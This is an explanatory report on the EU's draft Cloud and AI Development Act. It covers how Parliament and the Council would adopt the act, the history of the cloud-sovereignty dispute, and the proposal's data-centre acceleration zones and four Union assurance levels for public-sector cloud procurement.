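# The Cloud and AI Development Act in the European Parliament and the Council

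## What is the Cloud and AI Development Act, and who has to agree to it?

The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) is a draft European Union regulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 3 June 2026 to get more data centres built in Europe and to make public bodies less dependent on cloud and AI companies from outside the EU. It becomes law only if two bodies approve the same text: the European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the national governments. Either body can amend the proposal first. If adopted, the regulation will apply directly in all 27 member states once it is in force.

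### Cloud computing, and why AI needs it

Cloud computing means using someone else's computers over a network, on demand, instead of buying and running your own. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) defines it as a digital service that gives customers remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", a definition taken from an existing EU cybersecurity directive. "Elastic" means that customers can take more capacity when they are busy and give it back afterwards. The definition also covers the delivery of AI systems that customers use remotely, but not the systems themselves or their underlying models.

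ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts cloud services into three types according to what the customer gets. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, goes through them:

- **Infrastructure.** The customer rents raw processing, storage or networking. A typical product is the virtual machine, a simulated computer on which customers install their own operating system.
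- **Platform.** The customer builds and runs its own applications with the provider's development tools, as on Microsoft's Azure App Service.
- **Application.** The customer uses finished software, such as an office suite or a videoconferencing program.

A simple AI model may not need any of this, but a large one usually does, because training a large language model (the kind behind chatbots) takes high-performance computing that few organisations own. Running a trained model takes less computing power. A small model will run on an ordinary computer, while a large one needs powerful servers, which a company can own or rent from a cloud provider. A firm that wanted to avoid the cloud would have to buy and maintain enough machines for its busiest day, and some would sit idle on other days.

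### The two problems

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), in which Commission staff set out the evidence for the proposal, names two problems: the EU has too little computing capacity, and it depends on non-European companies for cloud and AI services.

The industry measures data-centre capacity in electrical power, since both the servers and their cooling depend on it. The Commission put the EU's installed capacity at 12.4 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, almost 3 GW short of demand. If policy doesn't change, it expects capacity to grow by 12% a year, to around 42 GW in 2036. Demand would grow one percentage point faster from a higher starting point, leaving a gap of 19 GW. These projections come from the central scenario of a study commissioned by the Commission; the gap is 12 GW in the low-growth scenario and 23 GW in the high-growth one. The capacity figure excludes data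 centres that companies run for their own use, so the true total is higher.

Capacity is also unevenly spread, with Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland accounting for 65% of the EU market. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, and grid operators have in effect stopped accepting new ones in Dublin. In the established hubs, a new data centre waits seven to ten years for a grid connection, compared with three to five in Italy or Spain. Scarcity has also pushed up the average asking price for a 100-kilowatt lease in Europe, which has risen by 51% since 2022. The EU has 20% of the world's installed capacity and the United States has 42%, although the two economies are of similar size.

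Europe depends heavily on American cloud providers. The European Commission estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 70% of the European cloud market (the figure in the proposal itself is "over 70%"). The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. European companies' combined share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has hardly changed since, while the market kept growing.

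Commission staff see two risks in this. One is that a foreign government could cut off a service. They cite the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost a service after the United States sanctioned him. The other is that a foreign government could get access to data. The US CLOUD Act allows American law enforcement, with a valid warrant or other legal process, to oblige a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over customers' data wherever it is stored. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities.

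Building more data centres in the EU would not necessarily make it less dependent on foreign providers, because the Commission counts capacity by where the data centre is and dependence by where the company has its headquarters. A new Amazon data centre outside Warsaw would narrow the capacity gap but would not raise European providers' 15% share. Non-European companies are driving most of the current expansion, so the EU could plausibly reach its capacity target and remain just as dependent as before. The proposal therefore has separate measures for capacity and dependence.

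The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments before the Commission may act on them, gave this one two negative opinions before a positive third (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2026). In the first, the Board found that staff had not established the root causes of the EU's weak position and that their ratios of benefits to costs were "not plausible". In the second, it still thought the benefits were overestimated. In the third, on a version submitted on 30 April 2026, it asked for a fuller account of the cost of moving from one cloud to another. The Board did not dispute the figures for present capacity or market share, but its doubts about the causes and remedies mean that those parts of the assessment should be read with the most care.

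### What the proposal contains

The proposal has five parts, called titles. Title I sets out the subject matter and definitions. Title II would create EU programmes for research and deployment in cloud and AI, and would require each member state to adopt a national strategy. Under Title III, member states would designate data-centre acceleration zones, where data centres would get permits faster. Title IV, by far the longest, would grade cloud services on four Union assurance levels according to their protection from foreign control, and would require public bodies to buy services at the level that suits the risk. Title V contains the closing provisions, including the Commission's powers to add detailed rules later and a review after five years.

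### From proposal to law

The EU makes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure, set out in Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. Under this procedure, the European Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council", according to its file summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*.

The European Commission approves a draft and sends it to the two co-legislators, the Parliament and the Council. In Brussels usage, this approval means the Commission "adopts" its proposal, and the word has led to misreporting. Corporate Clapback's *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act Mandates Preference for European Tech* reported that the EU "has passed" the Act. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Accelerates with Cloud Sovereignty Push* (2026) opens by saying that the "EU formally adopts" it, then calls it a proposal a few lines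 later. Both are wrong about the law, and the Commission's adoption of the proposal on 3 June does not require any public body to change how it buys. The mistake is understandable, since a Commission web page has the phrase "adopted on 3 June 2026" directly after the Act's name. Digital Watch's *EU proposes Cloud and AI Development Act* correctly says that the Commission "has adopted a proposal".

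In Parliament, a committee takes charge of the file and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's amendments. This file has two rapporteurs. Their draft report sets out the changes they want and is not binding. Other members then table their own amendments, and the rapporteurs seek compromises with the shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file for the other political groups. The committee votes on the result. The EU's two advisory bodies, the European Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions, also give opinions, which Parliament and the Council can ignore.

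**The plenary mandate.** A committee that wants to negotiate with the Council needs the backing of the plenary, the full Parliament. Its decision to negotiate is announced in plenary, and members can demand a vote on it. If nobody does, or if the committee wins the vote, its text becomes Parliament's negotiating mandate. According to a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2025), Parliament's negotiating team originally did not include the shadow rapporteurs or have to report back to the committee, and nobody told the plenary that talks were about to start.

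**The Council's working party.** The Council works on the proposal at the same time as the Parliament. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) describes three levels: a working party of national officials, then the member states' ambassadors to the EU (a committee known as Coreper), then the ministers. The Council presidency chairs the talks and drafts the compromise texts. It passes to a different member state every six months, and Ireland holds it in the second half of 2026. The presidency writes these drafts to try to find a majority, and they do not commit any government, including Ireland's.

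When enough governments can accept a text, ministers can adopt it as a general approach, which shows Parliament the Council's position. If the text is not ready, the presidency may give ministers a progress report instead. A 2012 Council note on the wording of ambassadors' agendas lists the two as separate items, and only the general approach is an agreed position. A general approach is still not final, because the Council cannot adopt its formal position until Parliament has given its own, according to the Council's guide *The decision-making process in the Council*.

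Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in trilogues to settle a common text. Some of these meetings are technical, among officials, and others are political. Their agreement is informal, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about*, and has to go back to the institutions for approval.

To adopt the act formally, Parliament votes on the agreed text in plenary, and the Council then approves the same wording. The presidents of the two institutions sign it, and it appears in the EU's Official Journal. If Parliament and the Council cannot agree at this first reading, there can be a second. If that also fails, a conciliation committee has six weeks to agree on a joint text. At the third reading, each institution can only approve or reject that text, according to EU Monitor's *Ordinary legislative procedure (COD)*. If either rejects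 it, the proposal falls.

Parliament and the Council settled 89% of their laws at first reading in the 2014–2019 term and 86% in the next, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, largely thanks to trilogues. The two institutions will therefore probably settle CADA's content in their negotiating mandates and the bargaining that follows, then confirm it in the final votes. The treaty sets no deadline for the first reading.

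### Counting votes in the Council

Parliament decides by majority vote. The Council needs a qualified majority. According to the Council's *Voting system* page, this means that at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) vote in favour, and that those states have at least 65% of the EU's population.

Any thirteen states can therefore block a law, however small they are. A smaller group can block it if it includes at least four states and has more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35%, but because they are only three states, they cannot block a law that the other 24 governments vote for.

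An abstention counts as a vote against a proposal under qualified majority voting, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page. A government that abstains because it is undecided about CADA therefore adds to the opposition, and the Irish presidency has to persuade 15 governments to vote for the proposal.

### The research service's briefing

Parliament's research service writes briefings on pending laws for members. Tristan Marcelin wrote the one on CADA, last updated on 18 November 2026. Marcelin presents the proposal as a response to recent calls from both Parliament and the Council for more digital sovereignty, meaning the EU's ability to act independently in digital matters while staying open to global networks. Marcelin finds that several EU stakeholders support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about their access to the European cloud market and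 consider the proposal discriminatory.

The briefing comes from Parliament but does not state Parliament's position, which Members decide by voting. Marcelin (2025) wrote an earlier briefing, *Cloud and AI development act*, before the proposal came out. Its stated purpose was to "inform Members" and set out choices they might wish to explore. In the later briefing, Marcelin takes the two problems from the Commission's impact assessment, so it is not an independent source for them. Where the European Parliamentary Research Service and the Commission agree about what is wrong with Europe's cloud market, they rely on much of the same evidence.

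## What had Parliament and the Council asked for before June 2026?

The idea of a Cloud and AI Development Act came from outside Parliament and the Council. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, recommended it in September 2024 in a report on competitiveness for the European Commission. Parliament and the governments adopted their formal requests between October 2025 and January 2026, after the Commission had consulted the public on its plans. The requests could still influence the Act's contents, and many of them concerned what makes a cloud service "sovereign", which loosely means safe from foreign governments' laws and decisions.

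### Draghi's recommendation

Draghi wanted the EU to become less dependent and more competitive, and saw computing and AI as a way to do both. He was not hopeful about Europe's own cloud industry. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he judged that industrial alliances such as Gaia-X, a European data-exchange project, had achieved very little. Several member states had promoted a compromise in which a European company works with a large American provider but keeps control of security and encryption. Draghi called this Europe's "second-best" option because the core technology still comes from outside the EU.

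He recommended the Act and a single EU-wide cloud policy for public administrations and their purchasing. Later in 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave both tasks to Henna Virkkunen, the new executive vice-president for tech sovereignty. *Clearing the cloud* (2025), which Implement Consulting Group produced with Google, a company with an obvious interest in the rules for sensitive cloud services, describes harmonising those rules across the EU as one aim of the Act.

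### The dispute over cloud certification

The EU had already failed for several years to agree on rules for sensitive cloud services. *Technical is political* (Bômont, 2025), a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies, traces the dispute to December 2020, when ENISA published a first draft of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). The scheme was voluntary and had three levels of assurance. Providers would have had to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied to it.

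After a public consultation, the Commission asked ENISA for stricter requirements. At the highest level, data could not be subject to non-European law. Providers would have to host and process it only in the EU, have their headquarters in Europe and be majority-owned by Europeans. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not meet those conditions.

Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden objected to the clause in July 2022 in a joint non-paper, an informal discussion document. They argued that it excluded too many companies and brought politics into a technical scheme. France, Italy, Spain and Germany supported the clause. The French national scheme, SecNumCloud, already had a similar requirement, which reportedly inspired the EU one. When ENISA included sovereignty requirements in its draft of May 2023, the Netherlands gathered a coalition of twelve states against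 them.

The certificate was voluntary, but the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, lets governments require certain sectors or critical entities to use only certified providers, so the certificate's top level could have determined who could sell to much of the public sector. Bômont also finds commercial and security reasons for the split. The Netherlands and Poland had agreements with large American providers, while many French companies had spent heavily on meeting SecNumCloud. Baltic and eastern European governments, under regular Russian cyberattack, wanted the best protection available off the shelf, which was often American.

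ENISA dropped the requirement in March 2024 and left the matter to national regulators. Large European companies protested that this would fragment the market and let providers choose the most lenient country. Government experts were due to approve the scheme on 18 June 2024, but it came off the agenda the weekend before. According to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*, the Commission had not yet issued guidelines on how member states could add their own criteria. The Council pressed for faster progress in September 2024, but the scheme was still not in place when Bômont wrote in November 2025.

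The same division could affect CADA. France, Germany, Italy and Spain together could block a law they thought too weak. The twelve opponents of 2023 needed one more government to be able to block a law by number alone. Ireland, which signed the 2022 non-paper, now chairs the Council's talks on CADA.

Both camps have shifted, however. Denmark announced in June 2025 that it would start moving government systems off Microsoft, and members of the Dutch parliament proposed that at least 30% of government IT should rely on Dutch or European clouds. France and its allies saw that American companies were designing "sovereign" services to meet European specifications, so strict criteria alone would not end American dominance. Bômont thought these shifts made a compromise possible, but described the momentum as modest.

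### Parliament's resolution

Parliament can write reports on its own initiative, without a Commission proposal, and adopt them as non-binding resolutions. Its industry committee assigned one such report, on technological sovereignty, to Sarah Knafo, a French member from the far-right party Reconquête.

Knafo's first draft made specific demands about the cloud. The law firm CMS's *The comeback is on* (2025) summarises two of them: member states should be able to reserve strategic public contracts for European companies that met sovereignty criteria, and the top EUCS level should match SecNumCloud on immunity from foreign laws and on corporate control. The second demand was for the clause that ENISA had just removed.

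Four other groups then negotiated a different text: the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberal Renew and the Greens. Newman (2025) reported on 20 May, in *US cloud providers face more pressure as EU lawmakers urge digital sovereignty*, that their draft would ask the Commission to define a "sovereign cloud" and explain how the definition would fit into the planned Act. In June 2025, the committee approved the report with the four groups' compromise by 63 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*.

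The plenary adopted it on 22 January 2026 by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions and 109 members not voting, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*. About two thirds of all members supported it, and heise online's *Digital liberation* attributes the majority to the same four groups.

Accounts differ on who wrote the final text. Rolland-Calligaro (2026), in *What a vote on technological sovereignty tells us about today’s Europe*, published by Renew, reports that the pro-European groups sidelined Knafo and completely rewrote her report. Christophe Grudler, a Renew member, said she had not written "a single line" of it. In Parliament's press release after the committee vote, Knafo presented the work as her own, citing the "concrete proposals" she had developed. Renew is a political opponent of Knafo, so its account needs some caution, but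 the final text is very different from her draft on cloud services.

The European Parliament's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2026) called for an Act to strengthen European data infrastructure, promote European cloud providers and build a single market for cloud and AI. Members noted that the EUCS talks "have not brought any results" and that technical discussions could not settle the problem of foreign laws. They asked the Commission to use the Act to define a sovereign cloud and to say where that definition would apply. They also wanted a strategy for relying less on foreign providers, fewer barriers to switching between clouds, and more public investment in data centres.

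Parliament was much more cautious on public contracts than Knafo had been. Members wrote that the use of "specific award criteria" in procurement "may be promoted" where critical dependencies exist. An award criterion gives a bidder extra points, whereas Knafo's version would have let governments exclude non-European bidders.

The vote shows broad support for reducing dependence, but it is weak evidence of how members will vote on CADA. They could support the resolution without agreeing on how strictly to define sovereign cloud, because they had asked the Commission to write the definition.

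### What the governments asked for

National governments made their requests in three texts over about six weeks in late 2025. The texts are not legally binding, and none is a Council negotiating position on CADA.

The first came from the European Council, made up of the heads of state or government. It is separate from the Council of ministers, and it sets the EU's political direction but does not pass laws. Its *Conclusions* (2025) of 23 October invited the Commission to "remain ambitious" about Europe's sovereign digital transition in its upcoming proposals, including the one on cloud and AI. The leaders did not define sovereignty or mention a preference for European suppliers, but they called for close collaboration with "trusted partner countries". Eunews (2025) read this passage as a compromise between France, which has long favoured national independence in key technologies, and Germany,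 which wanted Europe to stay open to the global market. Germany had supported the sovereignty clause in the EUCS, however, so its position is not simply the opposite of France's.

In November, governments signed the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, also known as the Berlin Declaration. It is a political commitment made outside the EU's institutions, and the signatories described it in the text as non-binding. They wanted effective protection for Europe's most sensitive data against laws from outside Europe, but called self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable". They supported targeted public procurement to raise demand for EU suppliers and increase their market share, but did not mention the planned Act.

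The ministers' text is the most useful of the three for CADA because ministers from the same governments will vote on the law. In the Council of the EU's *Conclusions on European Competitiveness in the Digital Decade* (2025), approved on 5 December, they looked forward to the proposal and called for "common criteria for sovereign cloud services". They wanted the criteria to address the risks of dependence, including the reach of foreign laws, "for highly critical use cases". They also repeated the declaration's point about procurement almost word for word, adding "where appropriate". But they put it in a passage about the review of the EU's 2030 digital targets and only invited the Commission to consider it.

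The ministers had agreed that the EU needed common criteria, but not what the criteria should be. They had not reached even that much agreement over the EUCS. Limiting their request to highly critical uses probably made agreement easier, since governments that opposed a general exclusion of American companies could still accept strict rules for uses such as defence systems.

### The consultation and the missed date

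The Commission consulted the public from 9 April to 3 July 2025, according to its slide deck *The future of EU cloud policy*. CMS had earlier given the closing date as 4 June, so the Commission seems to have extended the deadline. It was considering three lines of action: research into more efficient computing, better conditions for building data centres, and secure EU-based cloud services for a narrow set of highly critical uses. It wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

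The European Parliamentary Research Service reviewed the plans and some of the replies in a December 2025 briefing. The companies did not divide neatly into Europeans and Americans. The French software company Dassault Systèmes suggested that a sovereign provider should be headquartered in the EU, while representatives of the large American providers opposed any such condition. Germany's SAP thought new rules were unnecessary because certified infrastructure, including under the EUCS, was sufficient, which was an odd argument because the EUCS had not been adopted. Google and Deutsche Telekom both warned about overlap with existing energy-efficiency reporting.

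Public contracts were especially contentious. The French IT company Sopra Steria wanted to use them to help European suppliers grow, and the research service reports that France and Germany recommended the same. Microsoft replied that discriminating against non-EU companies would breach the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled on a related issue in 2022, in a case about a tender for a supercomputer. The research service thinks the ruling suggests that an EU institution may use "EU added value" as a criterion, but that clearer rules would be needed for other kinds of purchase. Finland was more concerned about the new data centres, and wanted action to stop most of their benefits going to companies outside the EU.

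The research service thought the main challenge was defining a highly secure EU-based cloud. The Commission had already tried out a definition in its own procurement. In October 2025 it published a framework for a tender to supply EU institutions with sovereign cloud services over six years. The framework set several assurance levels for each objective, and the highest level required technology and operations to be entirely under EU control and subject only to EU law.

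The briefing also warned against expecting too much from the research programme, which resembled one in the 2023 EU Chips Act. The European Court of Auditors had forecast in 2025 that the EU would miss that law's target of a 20% share of the global chip market.

The slides gave December 2025 as the date for the proposal. By October the Commission had moved it to the first quarter of 2026, according to CENTR's *EU policy update October 2025* (2025), a newsletter from the association of European internet domain registries. The Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two negative opinions probably explain part of the delay.

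### Which requests the proposal met

The Commission met the request for common criteria. Parliament and the ministers had both asked it to deal with foreign laws, and the proposal's four Union assurance levels would give the EU one scale for measuring protection from foreign control. Parliament had asked for a definition, which suggests that a service would either count as sovereign or not. A scale is easier to agree on in principle, but it leaves people to argue over what each level requires and when a public body must use it. The proposal also covers more than the "highly critical use cases" that the ministers had in mind, since public bodies would have to match their other cloud purchases to a level too.

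Both Draghi and Parliament had wanted easier conditions for building data centres, and the proposed acceleration zones respond to that. The European Commission gave a weaker answer to Parliament's request for more public investment. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026), written before the proposal came out, it agreed that public money was essential, then described how the Act would speed up permits. It pointed to a separate proposal, the European Competitiveness Fund, as the main source of funding. That fund depends on negotiations over the EU's next long-term budget, so the Act could pass without the money Parliament wanted.

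The Commission also pointed to another law in response to Parliament's request for easier switching between clouds. It said that the Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, already obliges providers to remove barriers to switching, and that the Commission would enforce those rules.

The EUCS is still unfinished. Bômont argued that the EU could not fully implement the Act until it adopted the scheme. The Commission told Parliament that it was still committed to finishing the scheme, but it put the sovereignty question into CADA, where Parliament and the Council will have to vote on it.

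The impact assessment sets a goal of raising European suppliers' market share from about 15% now to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Companies from outside the EU would still hold the other 70%. The proposal's purchasing rules apply to public bodies, so reaching 30% would also depend on what private companies choose to buy.

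## What would the Commission's text require?

The Commission's text would put most of its obligations on national governments and public bodies. A cloud company would have to meet the sovereignty criteria only if it wanted public-sector customers, and most private companies could still buy from any provider.

Only the proposal's articles and annexes would be binding. The 91 recitals, numbered paragraphs that come before the articles, explain the articles' purpose but create no obligations. The explanatory memorandum and the financial statement set out the Commission's case for the proposal and would not become law. The capacity target appears only in the memorandum and the financial statement.

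### The capacity target

In the memorandum, the European Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in the next five to seven years and to meet the EU's needs by 2035. The financial statement gives 2030 as the date for tripling, as did the European Commission (2026) in an earlier answer to Parliament. The five-to-seven-year window was already in the European Commission (2025) consultation slides of June 2025, so it now falls a year later, while the 2035 goal has not changed.

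Tripling capacity from 12.4 GW in 2025 would bring it to about 37 GW. The Commission expects capacity to grow 12% a year without new policy, which would triple it by around 2035. To triple it within five to seven years of June 2026, the Act would have to bring that date forward by two to four years, to between 2031 and 2033. Tripling by 2030 would take growth of about 25% a year from 2025, twice the expected rate.

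No article contains the target, so nobody would break the law by missing it. Article 15 would only require the Commission to monitor capacity, demand and the gap between them, and to identify underserved areas.

The goal of a 30% market share for European providers isn't in the articles either. In the financial statement, the Commission wrote only that the share should rise by 2035. Agence Europe points out that European providers have only 17% of the market in the impact assessment's most optimistic scenario and 10% in its pessimistic one. These look like forecasts of what would happen without the Act, since the baseline scenario holds the share at 15%. If so, the Act would have to account for nearly all of the increase to 30%.

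### Faster permits for data centres

Article 10 would require every member state where new data-centre capacity is being built to designate at least one data-centre acceleration zone within six months of the Act's entry into force. When choosing sites, governments would have to consider electricity grid capacity, network connections, nearby uses for waste heat and environmental impact, and to prefer previously developed land to greenfield sites.

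Most of the time saved would come from work the government does before any developer applies. Under Article 13, it would carry out the planning and environmental assessments for the whole zone and issue an "aggregated baseline permit" covering the permits that data centres there commonly need. A developer would then apply only for permits specific to its installation. The permit procedure could take at most 12 months from a comprehensive application.

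Article 12 would entitle the developer to help from a single information point throughout the project. This office could coordinate building permits, environmental assessments, water use and applications to connect to the grid. Governments could use the offices that already do this for telecoms networks under the EU's Gigabit Infrastructure Act. Projects in a zone would also get the faster procedures in a separate regulation on environmental assessments, which was still a proposal when the Commission published CADA.

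Two gaps weaken the 12-month limit. Article 13 does not provide for automatic approval, or any other consequence, if an authority is late, and Recital 41 leaves grid connection permits out of the baseline permit, although the connection is often the slowest step. Under Article 10, governments would, "where appropriate", analyse the zones' energy needs and ensure that grid operators took account of them in their plans. That could help in regions with spare capacity, but in an established hub a developer could have every permit within a year and still wait most of a decade for power.

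Articles 10 to 13 set no conditions on who owns a data centre. Article 11 would require governments to allocate resources in a zone on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms" and to prevent companies from reserving them speculatively. Amazon could therefore build in a zone on the same terms as a European rival.

Article 14 would let the Commission designate individual data centres as strategic projects, whether or not they were in a zone. It would select them through open calls, and a project would have to meet at least two of five criteria:

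- It supports essential public functions, such as healthcare, research or public safety.
- It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- It helps to stabilise the electricity grid, for example with large clean generation or storage on site.
- It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
- It relieves a major shortage of computing capacity in its area and contributes significantly to the local economy.

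Strategic project status would last for the project's predicted lifetime, but the Commission could withdraw it if the project stopped meeting the criteria. The benefits are in recitals 42 and 43, not Article 14. Under those recitals, governments could support strategic projects within the EU's state-aid rules, and the projects would also receive support from EU programmes. These criteria don't concern ownership either, so an American company could qualify with a data centre that served public hospitals and had a large battery on site.

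### Research, AI centres and national strategies

Title II would create a Cloud Leadership Initiative and an AI Leadership Initiative, which the Commission and the member states would run as research and deployment programmes. Article 3 would give them eight objectives, including efficient data centres and platforms for AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals with some autonomy).

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list eight "grand challenges". The one on data centres aims to lower average power usage effectiveness across the EU to 1.15 and raise average server use towards 50%. Power usage effectiveness is a data centre's total electricity consumption divided by that of its computing equipment, so at 1.15, cooling and other overheads add 15% to what the equipment uses. The other challenges, such as developing the next generation of frontier AI,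 are open-ended. The proposal defines frontier AI as AI that approaches, reaches or exceeds the state of the art.

The initiatives would have no budget of their own. Article 6 allows support from EU programmes such as Horizon Europe, the main research fund, without fixing an amount. Articles 8 and 9 are a little more specific about computing time. They would let the Commission recognise frontier AI priority projects in which at least three member states pool their computing resources. The EU would at least match what those states contributed, as far as its share of time on the jointly owned EuroHPC supercomputers allowed.

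Article 5 would require every member state to set up Experience and Acceleration Centres for AI. The centres would help organisations, especially smaller companies and public bodies, adopt AI, find training and meet European suppliers. They would build on the European digital innovation hubs, which recital 3 describes as already "refocused" on this role, so the requirement partly amounts to renaming existing offices.

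Article 7 would give governments a year from entry into force to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy. The strategy would have to cover eight subjects, including data-centre capacity, public procurement and access to good data for AI. Governments would review their strategies at least every three years. A government whose existing strategy covered the Act's objectives would not need a new one.

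Each strategy would set its adoption goals in line with the "AI first" principle from the Commission's 2025 Apply AI Strategy. The principle would also guide the work of the AI centres. According to Recital 32, it urges organisations to reflect on their business processes and consider what AI could offer them, while taking the potential risks into account. No article would oblige a public body or a company to use AI, or to justify a decision not to.

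### The four Union assurance levels

Title IV is more demanding. Article 16 would create the four Union assurance levels, and Annex II sets out what a cloud service must do to reach each one. In the table, "foreign" means from outside the EU, and "control" includes ownership as well as influence through board seats, loans or long-term contracts.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
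| **Who checks** | The provider assesses itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |
| **Location** | Provider, equipment and customer data in the EU; support may come from elsewhere | Subcontractors, staff and support also in the EU | As level 2, and staff are EU citizens | As level 3, and sensitive data cannot leave even at the customer's request |
| **Ownership** | Foreign control allowed | Foreign control allowed, with safeguards | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country | No foreign control |
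| **Foreign law** | The controlling country must not require early reporting of software flaws to its authorities | The provider must also prevent foreign access to data, foreign disruption and the application of foreign sanctions | As level 2 for providers from approved countries | Rules out foreign control altogether |
| **Software supply chain** | No full audit of components | Full list of components; harmful remote features blocked; code audits and a migration plan for foreign software | As level 2 | No foreign control over how components develop |

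The levels are cumulative, so a service that fails one criterion at level 2 cannot reach level 3. Levels 2 and 3 also require a cybersecurity certificate graded at least "substantial", and level 4 requires one graded "high". The certificates would come from an EU certification scheme such as the long-delayed EUCS. Until the EU has such a scheme, providers could use national certificates or, where there are none, show that they meet the highest standards under EU law.

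Annex II excludes hardware, so a level 4 service could run on American-designed chips. AI models also seem to be outside the criteria, because the Commission's definition of a cloud service leaves them out. A European provider could apparently offer an American model on a level 4 cloud.

Level 1 would do little to limit foreign governments' access to data. It would keep the data in the EU, but an American-owned provider could meet every level 1 criterion and still have to comply with a US warrant under the CLOUD Act.

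At level 2, much would depend on the auditors. A foreign-controlled provider would need legal, technical and organisational measures to stop its owner, or its owner's government, from reaching customer data or disrupting the service. Annex III, which lists the evidence auditors should request, is stricter. The provider should be "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a demand for customer data, including encrypted data. A provider that stored only encrypted files and left the keys with the customer might therefore still fail, because it could hand over the files.

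The Commission wrote in recital 48 that the services providers have adapted for European customers "do not address the core sovereignty issues", yet Annex II leaves level 2 open to any foreign-controlled provider that can prove otherwise. Annex III has auditors ask every foreign-controlled provider for proof that the Commission has approved its country, but Annex II requires that approval only at level 3. Read literally, Annex III would exclude American-owned providers from level 2 as well, though it is only indicative and this may be a drafting error.

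For level 3, the Commission could approve a country under Article 18 if it met six conditions:

- The Commission has decided under EU data-protection law that the country protects personal data adequately.
- The country has no powers over providers that conflict with the EU's rules on foreign access to non-personal data.
- It cannot compel a provider to disrupt a service or to apply sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts those measures.
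- It does not obstruct the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market is open to EU cloud services.
- It gives EU-controlled providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States would currently struggle to meet the second and third of these because of the CLOUD Act and the sanctions that cut the International Criminal Court's prosecutor off from a service. The EU's data-protection decision on the United States also covers only companies that sign up to a transatlantic framework, and under recital 61 the Commission should consider such limits.

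A service under European control could still reach level 3 while using American technology. Annex III confirms that a joint venture with a foreign company can qualify, and the software criteria at that level allow foreign components with safeguards. This arrangement is close to what Draghi called Europe's second-best option. The service would not reach level 4 if the American partner controlled the software's development.

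A provider would apply for recognition in the country of its main establishment. For level 1, it would send the national authority its own statement of conformity and supporting evidence. For levels 2 to 4, it would first pay for an independent audit and get a positive opinion. The authority would have 60 days to assess the application, and authorities in other member states would then have 60 days to object. If the authorities could not agree, the Commission would decide. At level 1, small and medium-sized companies would skip this process, and their own statement would count automatically across the EU.

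Recognised services would go into a public register. An auditor would review each audited service every year, and providers would have to report any change that might affect their status, such as a takeover. Article 24 leaves penalties to the member states and gives customers a right to seek compensation.

### What public bodies would have to buy

A public body that needs a cloud service would not choose its own assurance level. Under Article 29, each member state would carry out a risk assessment within a year of entry into force and then at least every two years. EU institutions would carry out their own assessments.

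The government would start the assessment by identifying public activities that use the cloud and contribute to "the preservation of public order". These could be in any sector covered by the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, such as energy, health or public administration, or in areas such as defence, policing, justice and border control. The government would then assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4 after weighing the sensitivity and volume of the data, how unlawful foreign access would affect public order, and the effects of a service interruption.

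Article 2 does not define "public order", although the threshold depends on it. The term serves a legal purpose because the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which restricts discrimination against foreign bidders, has an exception for measures needed to protect public order. The Commission invokes that exception in recital 64. A government that applied the term very widely would make the exception harder to defend.

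Governments would make the first assessment of sovereignty risk, but they would have to follow a methodology set by the Commission and send it their results within three months. The Commission could impose a different level if it found theirs inadequate. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, the assessment would "remain within the competence of the Member States", though this is true only of the first decision.

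Under Article 30, public bodies whose activities do not meet the threshold would have to use services with at least level 1, while those whose activities do meet it could buy only services at levels 2 to 4. In recital 52, the Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels.

Level 3 excludes non-EU providers unless the Commission has approved their country, and level 4 excludes them whatever safeguards they offer. *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the approach as risk-based rather than an exclusion of non-EU providers, which fits levels 1 and 2.

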